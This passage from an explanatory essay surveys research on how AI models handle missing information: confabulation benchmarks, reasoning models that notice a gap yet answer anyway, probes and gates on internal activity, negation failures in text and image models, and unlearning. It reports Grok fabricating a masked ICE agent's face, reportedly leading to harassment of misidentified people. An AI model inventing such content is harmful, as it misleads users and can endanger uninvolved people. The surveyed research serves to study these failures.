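| Permission to give a plausible account if facts are lacking | 56.1% | 43.7% | 42.1% |
| An instruction to consult a named document, without supplying it | 57.1% | 50.8% | 39.0% |
| The role of a historian reconstructing a lost event | 58.0% | 34.3% | 58.8% |
| The role of a historian and storyteller in a group discussion | 59.7% | 36.1% | 33.7% |
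| A request for something clever, humorous or original | 55.9% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| A request for a plausible but false answer | 41.7% | 39.8% | 24.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5-chat had the study's highest score, 59.7%. Both "historian" prompts included the instruction to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". GPT-5-chat scored 51.0% with the plain prompt and no hint. Most other models stayed below 50% throughout.

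The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. The prompt about reconstructing a lost event raised the smaller OLMo-2 model's score by 20 points and lowered the larger one's by 14, so a prompt that improves one model's score may lower another's. All three models did worse when asked for a false answer, which suggests that their ordinary guesses contain some information about the missing event.

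That information may not always come from the timeline. The audit covered only OLMo-2, so GPT-5-chat could have read some of these documents in training. But the unaudited models showed no significant advantage over OLMo-2 models of similar ability, and OLMo-2-7B came within a point of the top score. Memorization is therefore probably not the main explanation.

The models did best on events about jobs and positions, reconstructing 44.8% of them on average, and worst on beliefs and opinions, at 24.9%. They were also less accurate near the end of a timeline. The student who labelled the sentences noticed that OLMo-2-32B handled broad statements about a person better than precise facts. It often got dates wrong, repeated events from elsewhere in the timeline or focused too heavily on one detail.

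### What a hidden answer cannot test

Researchers can hide an event only if somebody recorded it. A real gap contains what nobody wrote down or what somebody removed, and such events may differ from the recorded ones. Suppose that an archive records nine appointments for every opinion, while its gaps contain nine opinions for every appointment. These proportions are invented, but the success rates are the ones from *Critical Confabulation*:

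- accuracy on hidden events from the record: 0.9 × 44.8% + 0.1 × 24.9% = 42.8%
- accuracy in the real gaps: 0.1 × 44.8% + 0.9 × 24.9% = 26.9%

A researcher could measure only the first figure.

This problem affects inscriptions less, because weather and breakage cause most of the damage, and hiding letters at random imitates that reasonably well. Random hiding is a poor match for deliberate damage, such as when someone chiselled out a disgraced emperor's name.

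A reconstruction can also be similar to the original and still be wrong. If a biography says "In 1871 he became pastor of a church in Boston" when the church was in Baltimore, the sentence is close in meaning to the true one but names the wrong city. The network that scores the reconstructions gives more weight to a story's outline than to its topic, and the student who labelled the pairs judged their similarity, not their historical accuracy. Some of the reconstructions counted in GPT-5-chat's 59.7% may therefore contain wrong facts.

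The test also gives no credit for restraint. Microsoft's Phi-4 often refused when asked for a false answer, and it scored 4.9% with that prompt and no hint. Hartman's decision to leave the two girls as she found them would have scored zero. A different test could reward a model for leaving a gap open, but somebody would have to decide which gaps should be left open, and reasons like Hartman's are hard to turn into a score.

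The experiment also did not test marking. The plain prompt asked for the "exact missing event summary" in one sentence with no commentary, and the main results count one answer per gap, whereas the paper proposes offering several openly speculative possibilities. The researchers leave for future work both ethical safeguards and a way to track where each claim came from. Their results show that models can often guess the outline of a missing event, which is only part of what this view needs.

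### Guesses as hypotheses for an expert

Supporters can reply that a guess doesn't have to be true to be useful, provided that an expert treats it as a hypothesis rather than a claim about the past. A ranked list gives a historian candidates, including some she might not have thought of, to check against traces of letters, the width of the break and similar texts. The students' results with Ithaca support this reply, at least for short gaps in a formulaic kind of text.

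The reply depends on people still treating the guess as a hypothesis after the expert passes it on. Historians use the phrase "history from square brackets" for arguments that use an editor's supplement as evidence. Ithaca could contribute to this problem because its training texts include supplements by earlier editors. If several editors restored the same phrase in different inscriptions, Ithaca would learn to predict that phrase, and its prediction might then look like independent support for those restorations.

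Assael and colleagues answer that the process would be circular only if they claimed that Ithaca gives a single objective solution. They describe it as an aid that proposes plausible restorations, and they argue that the earlier supplements are also reasoned proposals that at least one expert accepted. This is a fair defence of how they present Ithaca's results, but it doesn't make a new prediction independent of an old conjecture. A historian would still need to know how much of the support for a restoration comes from surviving letters.

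One of their own demonstrations shows how easily a conjecture can be treated as fact. They had Ithaca restore all 378 missing letters of the decree about the Athenian alliance and compared the result with a standard edition. Ithaca differed from the edition in 45 places and their earlier model, Pythia, in 74, and the researchers counted each difference as a mistake. Wherever Ithaca's first choice differed, the edition's version was among Ithaca's top 20 suggestions. But the comparison measures only agreement with the editors, whose restorations are probably right in most places but can't be checked against the stone because the letters are missing.

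The reply also depends on having an expert reader. A specialist can reject a restoration that breaks a rule of Greek grammar, but the relative with the diary has little basis for choosing among three plausible Thursdays. A ranked list would at least show her that the day is uncertain, which the original summary did not. It would help her more if it included something she could check, such as the name of the employer whose attendance book might survive.

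### Pictures of remembered scenes

Sometimes the person who supplies the source is also the best judge of the result. Synthetic Memories, a project by the design studio Domestic Data Streamers, uses image generators to make pictures from people's recollections. *Art, community and AI* (2025) examines it alongside three other projects, including one that creates a queer photographic archive that never existed. The study distinguishes projects that respond to state violence or historical invisibility, recover cultural traditions, or try to restore personal memories. It calls images like these "synthetic vestiges", which can have symbolic and emotional value but are not historical evidence.

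That distinction gives the pictures a modest purpose, but it is hard to keep a picture to what a person remembers. A man may recall sitting in his grandmother's kitchen without remembering the colour of the tiles. He can leave the colour out when he describes the kitchen, but a realistic picture has to show some colour. Blurring the tiles or drawing them in outline would mark the uncertainty, much as hatching does in a painting.

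Another option is to show him several versions of the kitchen, as Ithaca shows several restorations. He could reject one with the window on the wrong side, which would bring the picture closer to his account. But he can only correct details he remembers. He may accept any plausible colour for the tiles, and his approval would not mean he remembered that colour.

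## Do models know when their source has run out?

A model can mark a guess as a guess only if it has some internal signal of where the source stops. Rewarding it for withholding guesses, or instructing it to withhold them, depends on the same signal. If a model detects a gap and fills it anyway, the failure comes after detection, and better training or prompts should help.

"Know" could mean that a model writes in its reasoning that something is missing, or that its internal activity differs between complete and incomplete sources. The internal difference may not show in the text, and it may or may not affect the answer.

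### Noticing what is missing and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, so researchers can check whether the working mentions that information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The questions covered mathematics, science, history and medicine, and each lacked information needed to answer it. Many came from AbstentionBench. A second language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information and whether the final reply withheld an answer.

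The original DeepSeek model mentioned the missing information on 45.3% of the questions but withheld an answer on only 18.6%. Gu and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the *detection-to-abstention gap*. The table divides their results into three outcomes.

| Model and method | Never mentioned the missing information | Mentioned it but answered | Withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
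| DeepSeek, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, prompt to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen, prompt to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

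When the original models failed, they usually didn't mention a problem at all. In about a third of DeepSeek's failures and 40% of Qwen's, the model noticed a problem and answered anyway.

Plain reinforcement learning gave a model 1 point for withholding an answer when information was missing or for answering a complete question correctly. It took away 1 point for withholding an answer to a complete question, and all other replies scored 0. This improved both noticing and withholding. (The paper's text puts Qwen's detection rate after this training at 77.8%, against 69.4% in its main results. The higher figure would leave more cases of answering after noticing.)

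The researchers' own method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, makes the decision a separate step:

1. The model begins its reasoning by checking what the question provides and whether anything is missing.
2. It gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable".
3. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it has to stop and withhold an answer. Otherwise it solves the problem.

The models first imitated 1,091 examples in this format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using the format, matching the reply to the verdict, and getting the right result. Only failed replies had their scores adjusted slightly for length. When a model answered but should have withheld an answer, the shortest such reply gained 0.1 points and the longest lost 0.1, which discouraged long speculation. Among wrong answers to complete questions, longer replies scored better.

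Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases where a model noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. It also cut the average reply to questions with missing information from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. However, it lowered accuracy on complete questions from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Part of the success comes from the format, since a model that has just written "unanswerable" must stop. Detection improved less evenly. DeepSeek's detection rate nearly doubled, but Qwen's reached only 72.9%, and the original Qwen model had already achieved 72.8% when a prompt told it to check first. In nearly all of its remaining failures, Qwen never mentioned the problem. Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

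A model may register a flaw in a question without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested this by interrupting reasoning models partway through unanswerable mathematics problems and asking them to explain why there was no answer. Models that later invented an answer often gave a correct explanation. But they had just been told that there was no answer, so a correct explanation doesn't show that they had already found the flaw. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, it could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy for most models.

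The researchers then built a system that monitored this signal and intervened when the signal suggested a flaw. With the system in place, one 8-billion-parameter model withheld an answer on 61% of unanswerable problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by about one percentage point.

### Reading a gap from internal activity

The simple classifier is a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

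P(unanswerable) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1) when the diary answers a question and (1, 3) when it doesn't. With weights of −1 and 1 and b = 0, the totals are −2 and 2, so the probe gives probabilities of 12% and 88% that the diary doesn't answer the question. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

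Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how well such probes work beyond the examples used to fit them. They gave six models questions that were unanswerable for different reasons. Some were mathematics problems with a missing quantity, some asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some had no known answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

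The probes averaged 0.94–0.98 on new questions from the dataset they were fitted to. On a different dataset of the same kind, they scored 0.77–0.97 for mathematics problems and 0.77–0.90 for passages. The passage scores are more relevant here because the diary with the missing Thursday resembles the passages.

A probe can succeed by detecting differences in wording rather than whether information is missing, but one of the passage datasets largely rules this out. It pairs every question with two sets of passages, one of which has a necessary paragraph replaced by a similar one without the answer. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 on this dataset, no better than guessing.

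Probes transferred less reliably between different reasons for unanswerability. Between mathematics problems and one set of passages, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the layer. Probes fitted to one set of questions with no known answer scored 0.46–0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. These low scores may not mean that models represent unknowable facts separately, because the answerable and unanswerable questions in the no-known-answer set came from different sources, and a word counter could separate them with a score of 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, the separation weakened in several models, and they leave the matter unresolved.

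Conversations were harder still. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Probes fitted to single questions usually indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. New probes fitted to conversations scored about 0.93. But when the researchers compared only messages at the same point in a conversation, counting words worked as well as the probes.

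### What a gate based on a probe achieves

Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe as a *gate*, which blocks the model's answer when the estimated probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds a cut-off. On single questions, the gate raised the share of correct behaviour from 32–43% to 52–61% across four models. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58–66%.

The gate's cut-off was often in the wrong place. For the two models examined in detail, a gate calibrated on other kinds of question blocked 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions in one passage dataset. Such a gate might never block an invented answer about Thursday, even if its probe ranked questions about Thursday as the most doubtful.

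In conversations, the gate made the model ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one of the missing requirements. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% of questions asked at random times. Yet the gate improved final results for only two of the four models and worsened them for one. With a gate that used the correct labels, the success rate was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the probe's gate. Much of the trouble came after detection, because the models often failed to use the user's reply well.

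### How a familiar name can suppress "I can't answer"

Detection can also go wrong because a model treats a familiar name as a sign that it knows the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. When a user asks which sport somebody plays, the process seems to work as follows:

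1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features by default. These make a reply beginning "I apologize" more likely.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features that strengthen this tendency, so the model declines to answer.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
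4. With the default suppressed, features related to Jordan and sport can produce "Basketball".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently named chess as the sport.

The same thing can happen without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

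Such mistakes may be hard to correct through training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions that it had answered wrongly by drawing on things it knew about the subject. It then refused only 33% of new questions of this kind.

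If the mechanism also operates when a user supplies a document, famous people's records could be especially risky. A question about a missing page of Charles Dodgson's journal contains a familiar name, unlike a question about Edith Marlow's birthplace. This is still a guess, because the examples from Claude concern facts learned in training.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that they had to change the features far more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and that activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

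### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, just as a thermometer on a boiler can give an accurate reading without being connected to the switch.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. But pushing the model's hidden state along a direction that also separated them perfectly made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Many of the invented names in the questions, such as "Norlandia", look made up, which may have made them easier to detect, although the model's activity also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones.

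Strong pushes can mislead in the opposite way by producing effects that never occur in normal use. Before the work on Claude, Ferrando et al. found features for known and unknown names and showed that pushing them changed whether a model answered (*Do I Know This Entity?*). Che and Li (2026) retested two of these features in Gemma 2 2B (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*). A strong push on the "unknown" feature raised withholding from 33% to 79%. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised withholding by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

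Che and Li then ran a test they call *installation*. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, and calculated

share transferred = (W_copied − W_known) / (W_unknown − W_known)

where W is the rate of withholding in each condition. If a model withholds on 60% of questions about unknown names and 20% of those about known names, and copying raises the 20% to 40%, the share transferred is 0.5. The reverse test, *removal*, copies the "known" value into the question about the unknown name and measures how much withholding disappears.

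| What the researchers copied | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown name" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known name" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The verb features show that the tests can detect a signal that a model relies on. The two name features have little effect by comparison, and possibly none. This is a serious correction to the earlier work on Gemma. It doesn't refute the account of Claude, which is a different model, but that account also depended on unusually strong interventions.

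The broader directions, which combine activity from many features, did better. In Llama, copying in a normal value was almost enough to produce the usual withholding, but removing it made little difference. Other parts of the network may carry the same information and compensate when it is removed.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can detect a gap and still answer. The researchers compared the scores a model gave to the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of a refusal. The difference between these scores is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so they could see which parts favoured answering. In all ten models they tested, these parts tended to act earlier than the parts that favoured withholding an answer, which often failed to outweigh them. On average, the models leaned towards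 answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

A small classifier that read these contributions separately chose correctly between answering and withholding 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own weighing of them. It also reduced needless withholding from 32% to 13%. So the models contained useful information that their output did not fully reflect. Amplifying the parts that favoured withholding worked less well. A moderate increase cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised needless withholding from 32% to 42%.

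### Gaps that leave no trace

All these experiments use questions that the model can't answer from what it has. A request for a summary is harder, because no question points to what is missing.

Models have struggled to find omissions even with the original beside them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked them what was missing. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed omissions and false alarms. With poems, three models scored about 99 at finding added lines instead. The researchers suspect the cause is *attention*, the process by which a model relates tokens to one another, because a removed line leaves no token to attend to. Inserting a marker at each omission improved scores by 35.7% on average.

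Those models are now old, but the same weakness appeared in August 2026. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Eight checker designs scored a note with added or altered content below a correct version 79–94% of the time. They scored a note with something missing below the correct version 50–63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

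Rewording the instructions didn't help much. Having the checker list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better. One version caught 25% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both had trouble when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

The relative with the diary has no transcript to compare it with, but can still tell from the dates that Thursday is missing, just as Dodgson's page numbers help show that pages are missing from his journal. But suppose a Friday entry once read, "My sister came to supper. We quarrelled. She left at nine." If a copyist drops the middle sentence, the entry still seems complete. The shortened text may be just as likely to come from a complete copy as from a cut one. If so, reading it leaves the prior unchanged, as with the page that damp destroyed.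 If 2% of such entries have cuts, the best estimate is still 2%. More training can't improve that estimate, because the text contains no evidence of the cut.

A model can still avoid filling such a gap. If a user asks whether the sisters quarrelled, it can reply that the entry doesn't mention a quarrel. That reply requires no information about the missing sentence, but the model can't tell the reader that someone removed it.

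### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine Che and Li's tests with sources like the diary. Researchers would write several hundred short documents, each in four versions. The first would be complete. The second would lack a passage containing a particular fact, but a date or page number would reveal the loss. The third would lack the same passage with no sign of the loss, and the fourth would replace it with a similar passage that doesn't contain the fact. Researchers would then ask a model to summarize each version and to supply the fact.

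They would then fit a probe to one type of document, such as diaries, and test it on others, such as case files, alongside a word counter. Finally, they would copy the probe's signal between complete and incomplete versions at its normal strength, to find out whether it changes what the model writes. The results would separate explanations that look identical from outside:

| Can a probe find a visible gap? | Does copying the signal change the answer? | Likely reason that the model fills the gap |
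|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | It doesn't detect the gap, so rewards and instructions will be unreliable |
| Yes | No | It registers the gap but doesn't use that signal |
| Yes | Yes | It uses the signal, but the tendency to answer outweighs it |

Repeating the experiment after training the model to withhold would show whether training improves detection or only the use of what the model already detects. The summaries of documents whose gaps leave no trace would check the test itself, because a probe that found those gaps better than chance must have picked up an accidental clue, such as length.

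A negative result could be misleading, because a linear probe can miss a signal that the network stores in a more complicated form. Copying the entire hidden state would help check for this. When Che and Li replaced a rare name for something with its common name, the model's accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole hidden state from the question with the common name reproduced nearly all of that gain, while copying the "known name" feature reproduced none. If copying the whole state made a model withhold an answer but copying the probe's signal did not, researchers would know that the information was present and that their probe had missed the part the model uses.

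## Can a model keep to a deliberate omission or forget on request?

Deliberately omitted content often still exists somewhere, perhaps in the request to leave it out, in an uncensored copy of the document or in what the model learned in training. A model can therefore fail by revealing the content as well as by inventing a replacement, whereas it can't reveal what was on a page destroyed by damp.

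### Instructions that name what they forbid

Suppose the diarist's Wednesday entry records an illness, and her family wants a summary that doesn't mention it. If they write "do not mention her illness", the word "illness" becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. In ordinary writing, a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again, because writers usually name things in order to discuss them. The words "do not mention" counteract this only as far as training has taught the model to follow such instructions.

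Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people, who tend to think of a white bear when told not to. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for it in nine open language models. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was generally more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest passages. Text on the same topic strengthened the effect most, and repetition strengthened it least. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

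Mann and colleagues measured probabilities, not what the models wrote. Their comparison prompts also left out the whole instruction, so none mentioned the word without forbidding it. The effect may therefore come from the mention alone.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,500 questions, such as what the capital of France is, that each had one natural single-word answer. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give that word, then told it not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each question.

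| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The curve that Rana fitted to the answers is

P(breaking the ban) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where P₀ is the probability without the ban and σ again converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The curve rises from 5% for a word the model would never have used to 45% for one it would always have used. Individual questions varied widely around it. If the diary mentions a doctor, medicine and three days in bed, "illness" is an expected word, and the family's instruction is more likely to fail.

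Rana also checked how often the ban backfired. When the model's most likely answer broke the ban, the instruction had raised the banned word's probability in 27% of cases, compared with 13% when the model obeyed. In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the rest it made little difference. Naming a word can therefore prompt a model to use it, but weak suppression is more common.

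The model did not simply overlook the words "do not". It paid them about as much attention when it failed as when it obeyed. The difference emerged in the last six of its 28 layers. For the most expected words, the probability without the ban was 93% on questions where the model went on to obey and 94% where it went on to fail. With the ban, these figures became 22% and 86%. (Part of that contrast follows from the definition of failure.)

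The test was harsh because the model had to answer with exactly one word. If it can't say "Paris", nearly every other one-word answer is wrong or useless, so obeying the ban could mean naming a false capital. A summary of the diary, however, can leave out the illness without saying anything false. A larger model may also do better.

Rana suggests describing the forbidden thing by category, stating what to include instead, and checking the output, but does not test these remedies. The family could ask for a summary of the diarist's work and visitors, so that the request doesn't name the illness. A program could reject any summary that contains "ill" or "illness", though it would let through "the doctor came twice on Wednesday". The safest method is to remove the passage before the model receives the diary and mark the place, because the model may otherwise treat Wednesday as an ordinary gap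 and fill it.

### A room with no elephant

Image models have more trouble with the word "no". In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on prompts such as a bathroom with no horse anywhere in the scene. The three proprietary systems, from OpenAI, Google and Ideogram, drew the forbidden object in at most 12% of images, while the five open models did so in 34–64%. On negated prompts from real users, the eight systems averaged 60%, so the researchers' templated prompts may have been easier than everyday requests.

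Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They wrote pairs of prompts with and without a negation and generated 916,272 images with six systems. Their automatic labels agreed poorly with people's judgments, so the results from human reviewers are more informative. The reviewers examined 600 pairs of images from two open models and saw the negated thing in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it.

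The prompts help explain the difference. Horses are rarely found in bathrooms, so a model has little reason to draw one there unless the prompt mentions it. Many of Gautam and colleagues' prompts negated the main subject, as in "There is not an ambulance on the road", or a property, such as whether a lamp is lit. Only 3 of the 600 pairs showed the thing when the prompt negated it but not when the prompt requested it. The models therefore tend to ignore negations and hardly ever reverse them.

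Colours provide the clearest evidence that a mention does harm. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated the colour. The test used ten colours, so a model that drew the cup without reading the word "red" and picked its colour at random would avoid red about nine times in ten, far more often than these models succeeded. For distances, such as "not far from the parking meter", negation made little difference, with accuracy of 45.8% and 43.2%.

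Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so image models are trained on few examples in which a named object is absent. Huang, Kim and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this inside three open models. They compared each prompt with a second version that requested the object outright. The models gave the object's name 83–90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the request, and gave cue words such as "no" and "hidden" less attention than ordinary words.

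Common scores can hide the failure. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, averaged 0.72 for images that wrongly contained the forbidden object and 0.66 for images that correctly left it out. A developer who chose models by this score would favour those that include the forbidden object. VQAScore, which is based on another model's answers to questions about the image, ranked the two groups correctly, averaging 0.32 for the wrong images and 0.85 for the correct ones.

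The most effective remedy was to remove the word from the prompt. Huang, Kim and colleagues had two programs rewrite the prompts before five open image models received them. Ideogram's rewriter usually dropped the forbidden object, and the failure rate fell to 11% or less for every model. The rewriter made for Qwen-Image usually stated that the object was absent, and Qwen-Image's own failure rate rose from 64% to 81%.

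Many image systems also have a separate field for unwanted content, called a *negative prompt*. At each step the model makes one prediction from the ordinary prompt (p) and another from the negative prompt (n), and a program combines them:

prediction = n + w × (p − n)

The weight w is greater than 1. If p is 3, n is 5 and w is 2, the result is 5 + 2 × (3 − 5) = 1, which is further from the unwanted 5 than the ordinary prediction of 3. The method uses the word "elephant" to steer the image away from elephants. *VSF* (2025), which proposes a faster version, warns that a model may still draw an object that it strongly associates with the rest of the scene.

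Other remedies change how the system represents the prompt. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the negated concept from the prompt's numerical representation, and reports up to 37% higher accuracy on 107 prompts. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) uses auxiliary prompts, and reports that earlier methods often avoided the object but made the image somewhat worse. But improving how the text encoder handles negation may not be enough. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave an old image model a text encoder trained on negation, the model's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

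In Huang, Kim and colleagues' test, proprietary systems lost their advantage when the prompt mentioned something out of sight, such as words on the side of a whiteboard that a man holds against his chest. Every system mishandled at least about half of these images, usually by showing what should have been hidden. Google's Nano Banana did so in 95% of them.

### Masked faces and blacked-out names

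In those prompts, the user had supplied the hidden words, but people also ask models to uncover things that appear nowhere in the source.

On 7 January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent fatally shot Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Social media users then asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to "unmask" the agent in a frame from an eyewitness video. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) shows the original frame beside a result with a clear, uncovered face. One Facebook post used such an image to ask for help identifying the agent.

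PolitiFact found that the agent kept his face covered in the video and that the circulating pictures differed, with the man smiling in some and holding his phone with both hands in others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* records that the fabricated face reportedly led people to misidentify and harass others.

A frame can show hair, eyes and build, which rule out many people. Gizmodo understated this when it called the result about as useful as a random photograph from the internet. But the camera recorded nothing of the face under the mask, so the model had to fill in that part from its prior, as it would for the torn corner of a photograph.

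Recovering a hidden face differs from inventing one in whether the result depends on who was really there. Suppose two men look identical apart from the part of the face that the mask covers. The camera records the same frame for both, so

p(output | frame, man A) = p(output | frame, man B)

A model given only that frame will produce the same faces with the same probabilities no matter which man wore the mask, so a face that turns out to be right is still a guess.

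The same test applies to a name under a black bar. Suppose a report from Edith Marlow's mill names a weaver who informed on the union, and somebody has blacked out the name. If the mill employed 200 weavers and the report gives no other clue, a model that writes "Edith Marlow" makes an accusation that is 99.5% likely to be false. If the report's other details fit only two weavers, a guess between them has a 50% chance of being right, but it also does more to defeat the redaction and may still accuse the wrong weaver.

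A blur preserves some information about what it covers, but as with reconstructed scans, a sharp face can match the blurred pixels exactly and still show the wrong person.

A recovered name also has a source that somebody can check, such as an unredacted copy that a court has released. A model without such a source should say that the name is withheld and not guess. Adding "probably" to a guess would not protect the person it names.

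### Training a model to forget

Removing a passage from a diary takes a moment, but a fact learned in training has no single location in a network. Developers who want to remove it use *unlearning*, which usually works as follows:

1. They collect a *forget set*, such as every document about one person.
2. They collect a *retain set* of material that the model should still handle normally.
3. They measure the model's *loss* on each set. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, so it is low when the model assigns the text a high probability.
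4. They adjust the model's parameters to raise the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.
5. They test whether the model has lost the unwanted knowledge and kept the rest.

The simplest version of the fourth step minimizes

total = L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the loss and λ sets how much forgetting is worth. The losses below are invented.

| Model | Loss on forget set | Loss on retain set | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 1 |
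|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| After moderate unlearning | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| After heavy unlearning | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

With λ = 0.5, moderate unlearning has the lowest total, and the model still works almost as well as before. With λ = 1, heavy unlearning has the lowest total, even though it has ruined the model's general ability. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the total can keep falling as the model gets worse. Many later methods therefore give the model a specific target to learn in place of the forgotten text.

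An early example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a Llama 2 model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. They first trained a copy further on the books, to find out which words the books make more likely. They then calculated a "generic" score for each possible next word:

generic score = original − α × max(0, copy − original)

Suppose the text so far is "Harry's best friend is". Again using invented numbers, say the original model gives "Ron" a score of 6 and "Jack" a score of 4, and the copy gives them 9 and 3. With α = 2, the generic score for "Ron" is 6 − 2 × (9 − 6) = 0, and the score for "Jack" stays at 4. The researchers also replaced distinctive names and terms with ordinary ones and then trained the model to make the generic predictions.

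The method therefore replaced what the model was supposed to forget with material from the prior, much as an image model removes one car from a street and paints another. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director instead of saying that it didn't know.

*OBLIVIATE* (2025) gives sample outputs from a later unlearning method, and the results are similar. When a prompt described the house-elf Dobby gaining his freedom on receiving a gift, the model continued with "a large sum of money from a wealthy donor" instead of the sock he receives in the novels. For a question about a fictional author from TOFU, a standard unlearning test, the output was blank. When the prompt named her book but not her, the model described the book in general terms that could have come from memory or from its title. These are only a few examples, but they show that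 a model unlearned with one method can give no answer to some prompts and invent details for others.

### Whether a model that has forgotten will say so

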